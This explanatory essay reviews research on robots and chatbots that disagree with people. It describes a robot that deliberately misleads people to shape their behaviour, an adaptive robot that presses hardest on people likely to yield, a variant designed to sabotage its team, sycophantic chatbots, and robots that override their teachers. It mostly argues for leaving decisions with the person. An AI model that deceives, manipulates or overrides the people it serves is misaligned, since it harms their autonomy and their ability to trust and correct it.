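People therefore wanted the strength of the refusal to match the seriousness of the request. An earlier study with a different robot found the same pattern. Putting an object in the wrong box is an honest mistake, so a rebuke would almost certainly seem too harsh. The Darmstadt robot's "I am not sure if it is a good idea" is closer to the milder response, and its tone is probably not the main reason some people rejected its suggestions.

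A teacher may feel differently, though, because the participants only watched a video of the robot correcting a player, who showed no reaction to the refusal. The study measured how likeable, polite, direct and harsh the robot seemed, but not how much people trusted it. A blunt objection could annoy people and still make them rely on the robot more, particularly in an emergency.

Jackson and colleagues also varied the robot's gender through its name (Bob or Alice), its voice and the colour of its subtitles. After a strong refusal, male participants seemed to like the male robot more and the female robot less. Participants of both genders tended to find a robot of their own gender less harsh. Both overall patterns were statistically significant, but comparisons between individual groups were not. People also found the robot too polite when it refused a request from a man.

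These patterns are hard to interpret because likeability depended on a combination of all five factors in the experiment, including the participant's gender and the gender of the player making the request. The three gender factors alone divided 118 people into eight groups of about 15. Gender also affected perceived harshness much less than the seriousness of the request and the robot's wording did. Partial eta squared, a standard measure of effect size, was 0.40 for seriousness, 0.20 for wording, and at most 0.06 for any effect involving gender.

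Other research also gives little reason to choose a robot's gender to make its objections more welcome. *Robot's Gendering Trouble* (Perugia and Lisy, 2022) reviewed 35 papers on humanoid robots, with 3,902 participants in total, and concluded that a robot's gender doesn't affect how much people like or accept it, but does affect how they stereotype it. Most of those experiments weren't about refusals, so they don't rule out an effect there. But they make it less likely that the complicated pattern in one study of 118 people will hold elsewhere.

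### Chatbots that agree and chatbots that don't

Much larger experiments on disagreement have used chatbots, and in these people generally trust a chatbot more when it takes their side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two such experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a chatbot's reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

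Trust in the agreeing chatbot's ability was 6% higher in the first experiment and 8% higher in the second. Trust in its morality was 6% and 9% higher. In both experiments, people were 13% more willing to use it again.

The agreeing chatbot made people more certain that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they described it as objective or fair about as often as people described the disagreeing one. They apparently didn't notice that it favoured them, so their trust is poor evidence that its advice was good.

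In the second experiment, however, the researchers told the disagreeing chatbot to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Condemning someone's behaviour in a personal conflict is much harsher than suggesting a different box, so it is surprising that the difference in trust wasn't larger.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested a milder form of disagreement. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions (such as whether a four-day working week should become standard) with one of four versions of the same chatbot. One version had no special instructions, two were told to be agreeable to different degrees, and the fourth was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful.

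People trusted the accuracy-first version less than the default (an average of 3.73 versus 4.26 out of 5). They also found it less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Making the chatbot more agreeable brought no significant gain over the default, perhaps because the default was already very agreeable. In separate tests, the default's answer matched the user's stated view at least 72% of the time, compared with about half the time expected from a neutral chatbot.

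When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended with the right one 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the default and 9% for the most agreeable version. But the participants discussed questions of opinion, so they experienced the disagreement without any proof that it was useful.

A teacher in the sorting task can see after every attempt whether the robot was right. A robot whose objections prove correct could therefore recover the trust it loses by disagreeing, while a chatbot in a policy discussion may never get that chance. This is an inference, and it doesn't apply to household tasks that have no clear right answer.

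The accuracy-first chatbot didn't change people's opinions more often than the others, but people became less confident after 13.9% of their discussions with it, compared with 3.6% for the default. Naveed and Fain can't say whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the chatbot's tone, because the instructions affected both. A robot's challenge could likewise make a teacher less confident without persuading them. A robot that relies on the teacher's hesitation, as LUNAA does, might then discount good advice.

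People don't always prefer the most agreeable chatbot. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), average trust was 5.49 for a balanced chatbot, 5.17 for one that reinforced people's opinions, and 4.56 for one that opposed them. Trust in the opposing chatbot was significantly lower than in either of the others, though some people praised its reasoning. A robot might therefore do better to acknowledge the teacher's reason before giving its own. For example, it could say that the last orange object did go on the left, but this one is heavier.

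Some people complained about how the opposing chatbot handled pushback. A few found it pushy or rigid, but one thought it unreliable because "it changed its opinion to mine when I questioned it once". Similarly, one participant in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) compared a chatbot that always agrees to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously, while another thought it was fine for an AI to change its position if the user had good arguments.

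A robot that gives in whenever its teacher insists could make the same bad impression if it seems to have changed its mind. It can avoid this by obeying without claiming to agree, for example by saying, "I'll put it on the left, but I still expect that to be wrong." If the object turns out to belong on the right, the teacher has a reason to take the next objection more seriously.

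## Who should have the final word when robot and teacher disagree?

A designer must decide in advance what a learning robot will do when it disagrees with its teacher. The robot can obey every time, challenge the teacher and then accept their decision, override them when it is confident enough, or adapt to each person.

An obedient robot is easy to predict, and obedience protects people when the robot's model of the task is wrong. But obedience also wastes evidence that only the robot has, such as the weight in the sorting task.

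By overriding the teacher, a robot can act on that evidence immediately, which helps when there is no time to talk, such as when a wheelchair is about to hit a wall. In theory, the best possible robot would sometimes override a person who makes mistakes. But a real robot's confidence comes from the same model as its errors. For example, a delivery cart whose model leaves out spilling will be confident that faster is better however much soup it spills.

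A robot's challenge to an instruction combines what the robot and the teacher know. But it takes time and attention, and it helps only if the teacher can tell a good objection from a bad one.

The case for adapting to each teacher is that people differ so much. In the Darmstadt sorting task, eight of the 20 teachers accepted every challenge and six refused most of them, so no single rule would have suited everyone. But a robot that adapts may learn which teachers give in rather than which teachers are right.

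### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a robot and its teacher disagree 100 times, and the robot is right in 80 of the disputes and the teacher in the other 20. If the robot always obeys, the right decision is made 20 times, compared with 80 times if it always overrides the teacher.

If it challenges the teacher and lets them decide, the share that ends well is

p · a + (1 − p) · (1 − w)

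Here p is the share of disputes in which the robot is right, a is the share of right challenges that the teacher accepts, and w is the share of wrong challenges that the teacher accepts. If the robot is right in 80% of disputes, a teacher who accepts 60% of challenges regardless of merit decides 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of disputes correctly. A teacher who accepts 90% of the right challenges and 20% of the wrong ones decides 88% correctly.

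A teacher who accepted just as many challenges, but regardless of merit, would get only 66% right, so the aim is for teachers to accept or reject a challenge based on whether the robot is right.

The best rule also depends on how often the robot is right.

| Robot is right in | Obey | Override | Challenge, 60% accepted regardless | Challenge, discerning teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **30% of disputes** | 70% | 30% | 46% | 83% |
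| **50%** | 50% | 50% | 50% | 85% |
| **80%** | 20% | 80% | 56% | 88% |
| **95%** | 5% | 95% | 59% | 89.5% |

With a teacher who accepts challenges regardless of merit, at least one of the other two rules always does at least as well as challenging. With the discerning teacher, challenging beats both when the robot is right in 18% to 89% of disputes.

The robot should also revise its judgment based on the discerning teacher's answer. This teacher rejects 8 of the 80 right challenges and 16 of the 20 wrong ones, so when they insist, the robot is right in only 8 of 24 cases. It should then obey, although it was 80% sure before it asked. The other teacher rejects 32 of the right challenges and 8 of the wrong ones. The robot is still right 80% of the time when this teacher insists, so their insistence is no evidence of who is right. In the sorting task, a robot could learn which kind of teacher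 it has, because each attempt shows who was right.

These percentages apply only to disputes. If a robot and its teacher each pick the right box 90% of the time, they are equally likely to be right when they disagree, so a robot with an excellent overall record may have no better claim to the final word than its teacher.

### When one of the mistakes is irreversible

So far, every mistake has been equally harmful. Now suppose the robot is clearing a desk and disagrees with the person about whether to shred some papers. Shredding papers that the person needs counts as 10 points of harm, while keeping useless ones counts as 1, because someone can still shred them tomorrow. The robot is again right in 80% of disputes. The table shows the average harm per dispute.

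| Rule | Robot wants to shred, teacher wants to keep | Teacher wants to shred, robot wants to keep |
|---|---|---|
| **Obey** | 0.80 | 8.00 |
| **Override** | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| **Challenge, 60% accepted regardless** | 1.52 | 3.32 |
| **Challenge, discerning teacher** | 0.48 | 0.84 |

When the robot's choice is to shred, overriding the teacher is now worse than obeying, and would be better only if the robot were right in more than 91% of disputes. Even challenging the teacher does more harm than obeying if the teacher accepts challenges regardless of merit, because the teacher may agree to an irreversible mistake.

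When the teacher wants to shred the papers, the robot does best not to shred them, whatever the teacher decides. This refusal is fairly mild, since the teacher can still shred the papers themselves. In both columns, the robot seems to need stronger grounds for the irreversible action than for the reversible one, whoever proposed it. But it can apply this rule only if its model includes the harm.

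### Leading the people who will follow

A robot can adapt to each person by estimating how they respond to disagreement. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) tested this with a robot arm that people steered by joystick towards one of two bottles. The robot's model assumed that each person had a fixed *adaptability*, the probability that they would switch to the robot's goal after seeing the arm head there.

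Suppose the robot starts by treating adaptabilities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 as equally likely, so its average estimate is 0.5. It moves towards one bottle, but the person keeps pushing the joystick towards the other. If the robot can tell which bottle the person wants, its average estimate falls to 0.25, and then to 0.17 if the person insists again.

The robot earned 11 points for reaching the better bottle and 10 for the other. It lost up to 0.32 points for every step on which it seemed to be heading for a different bottle from the person's. At the full penalty, just over three such steps cancelled out the extra point, so the robot persisted only if it expected the person to give way soon.

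The 51 participants first said which bottle they wanted, and the researchers then made the other one worth more to the robot. One group worked with a robot that always went to the higher-value bottle, another with a robot that always helped them reach the bottle they wanted, and a third with the adaptive robot. Everyone did the task three times.

By the last attempt, nine of the 16 people with the adaptive robot were steering it towards the robot's preferred bottle. Only two of the 17 with the helpful robot ever changed goals. The adaptive robot's group therefore scored significantly higher than the helpful robot's group, but lower than the group whose robot always overrode them. Trust in the adaptive robot averaged 3.94 out of 5, which was significantly higher than trust in the overriding robot (p = 0.010) and not significantly different from trust in the helpful one.

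With such small groups, the comparison with the helpful robot could have missed a moderate loss of trust. The comparison with the overriding robot isn't quite fair either. The researchers told the other two groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs, but they don't mention warning the group whose robot always ignored them. Surprise may explain part of that group's lower trust. Still, the overview *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes the same pattern of better performance and similar trust in two other settings, joint manipulation and moving around people.

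A larger problem is that a person's adaptability doesn't show whether they are right. The robot in this experiment was right by definition, so people were always correct to give way. In a real dispute, the robot would overrule an accommodating teacher who was right and obey a stubborn one who was wrong. It would do better to record how often each person was right when they insisted.

### When both sides can be wrong

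In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024) had people steer a robot across a simulated frozen lake, an 8 × 8 grid with holes and slippery squares. Both the person and the robot had unreliable information, with some safe squares appearing slippery and some slippery ones appearing safe. After each instruction, the robot could carry it out, block it or make a different move, and the person could then accept or oppose the robot's choice.

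In the first study, which analysed data from 29 people, the robot used one fixed rule to decide when to step in but varied how it intervened. Teams scored highest when the robot took control, yet most people ranked last the robot that took control without an explanation. Most people's favourite was the one that blocked their move and explained why, although explanations didn't significantly improve the score.

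The second study tested a robot that adapts to how often the person complies. In simplified form, it estimates the probability of compliance as

(times complied + 1) / (times complied + times opposed + 2)

The estimated chance that a person will comply starts at one half and rises to 4/6, or 0.67, after the person has complied three times and opposed the robot once. Before each move, the robot uses this estimate to simulate 100 ways the game could continue, then picks the response with the best expected score.

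The 25 people in this analysis played two rounds with each of three robots: the adaptive robot, one that followed the earlier fixed rule, and a version of the adaptive robot designed to make the team fail. Teams scored significantly higher with the helpful adaptive robot than with either of the others, and 68% of people preferred it. Participants also trusted it more than the fixed-rule robot and said they were more willing to comply with it (p < 0.001).

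The results for likeability are less clear. The main text describes the adaptive robot as significantly better on every rating, but the supplement reports no significant difference in likeability between it and the fixed-rule robot. People may therefore have come to rely on the adaptive robot more without liking it more. "Willingness to comply" also came from a questionnaire, with items such as whether people would improve their decision after the robot stepped in, so it doesn't show how often they accepted good interventions and rejected bad ones.

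People may have trusted the adaptive robot more because it stepped in at better moments, not because it adapted to them. Besides adapting, it planned further ahead than the fixed-rule robot, which only checked the person's current move. Natarajan and colleagues compared the adaptive robot with a planner that had no model of the person, but only in simulation.

The version designed to fail also worked as intended and kept people from reaching the goal. A model of when people comply is as useful to a robot that works against them as to one that helps them.

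### A robot that misleads people for their own good

Influence is harder to defend when it depends on the person misunderstanding the robot. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) starts with a person and a robot setting a table. They would each prefer the other to carry the plates. On each of two trips, one of them can carry up to two plates. Both gain 1 point for every plate that reaches the table. Whoever carries n plates on a trip loses points, 0.2 · n² for the robot or 0.25 · n² for the person.

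If the robot carries two plates on both trips, the person gains 4 and the robot gains 4 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 2.4. If it brings only one plate on the first trip, a trusting person concludes that carrying is hard for it and fetches two on the second. The table then has one plate fewer, but the false impression raises the robot's gain to 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, while the person's falls to 3 − 1 = 2. A more suspicious person with good reason to think that carrying was easy for the robot would not have helped, and would have kept the full 4.

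Losey and Sadigh then had ten people use a keyboard to balance a simulated pendulum on a moving cart, together with a virtual robot. In five trials, the robot always helped. In the other five, the robot also aimed to keep people involved, so it began by pushing the pendulum off balance to get the person to take over.

It succeeded, as people were active for more of the time (p < 0.001), though the pendulum stayed upright for less of it. Their agreement that the robot wanted to keep the pendulum upright also fell, from 5.60 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale, although both robots had that goal. Yet they felt they understood the two robots about equally well (5.45 and 5.05), so they seem not to have noticed that the robot had misled them.

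There is a reasonable case for such a robot in rehabilitation, which Losey and Sadigh have in mind, because a patient who lets a machine do all the work gets no exercise. In one of their simulations, a robot first pulled a table the wrong way to get a person to push, and the robot and the person both did better than when the robot openly did its share.

The objection is that this manipulates people even when it benefits them. A robot that challenges an instruction gives the teacher a reason to consider, whereas the unbalanced pendulum changes people's behavior by giving them a false belief. They can't object to a purpose they don't know about, and they can't tell whether the robot's goal is to get them to exercise or to avoid carrying plates.

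One way to separate the cases is to ask whether the influence would still work if the robot disclosed it. A patient who agreed beforehand to a robot that sometimes makes the task harder would still have to catch the pendulum. The plate trick would fail if the robot said it could carry two plates. By this test, a sorting robot may let its teacher make a harmless mistake to learn from if the teacher has agreed to that, but it shouldn't fumble on purpose to teach them about weight. The adaptive robot arm falls somewhere in between because it disagreed openly but pressed hardest on the people it expected to yield.

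### Whose decision it is

The invented example assumes that one side is right, which makes sense for facts. The heavy object belongs in the right-hand box whatever the teacher thinks. A dispute about which shelf the glasses go on may have no right answer apart from what the person wants. The robot can still suspect a slip and mention that the glasses usually go higher up. If the person hears this and repeats the order, a slip is unlikely, and the robot has little reason to think the order is wrong. Overriding them would also take away a decision that belongs to them, even if the robot had correctly predicted that they would regret it.

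OpenAI takes a similar position in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its AI models to behave. The October 2026 revision, presented in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, but expects models to use judgment where instructions run out. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about someone who might regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this, but it should leave the decision to the person rather than treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

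The Spec also covers people who change their minds. In an example reported in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a person who once asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse now wants a chocolate cake. The model checks once, and orders the cake if they confirm. The Spec is for OpenAI's GPT models, not for robots that learn from a teacher, and the company acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow it.

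Responsibility is another reason to let the person decide, since whoever makes a decision should usually answer for the result. If a robot overrides a correct order and breaks something, the blame shifts to whoever built or deployed the robot, because the teacher ordered something else. If the robot obeys, the teacher bears more of the blame, but only for what they could have known. For example, a teacher who can't feel an object's weight has done little wrong by choosing the wrong box. If the robot includes its evidence when it challenges the order, a teacher who still insists is more responsible because they know the risk.

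A manufacturer could exploit that argument by building a robot that objects to nearly everything, so that there is always a warning on record. People would soon dismiss the warnings without reading them, and it would be unfair to hold a teacher responsible for ignoring the one that mattered. A warning fairly shifts responsibility to the teacher only if the robot's warnings are usually worth reading.

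A teacher's authority over their own preferences doesn't extend to other people's safety. Suppose a teacher orders a robot arm to swing a heavy box across a room, and sensor data indicate a 5% chance that a child is in the way. If the harm from an injury is rated 1,000 and the harm from an unnecessary stop is rated 1, the expected harm is 50 for obeying and 0.95 for stopping. The robot should stop, even though there is probably no child there, and stay stopped until someone has checked, because the teacher can't accept the risk on the child's behalf.

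The Model Spec also allows for this. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users direct the model's work within boundaries OpenAI sets, and the model should consider the circumstances of everyone affected.

Stopping isn't always safe, though. A wheelchair that halts halfway across a road endangers its user. And if 19 out of 20 stops are unnecessary, people will look for a way to switch the sensor off. Designers therefore have to decide, before anyone starts teaching the robot, which harms justify a refusal and how likely those harms must be.
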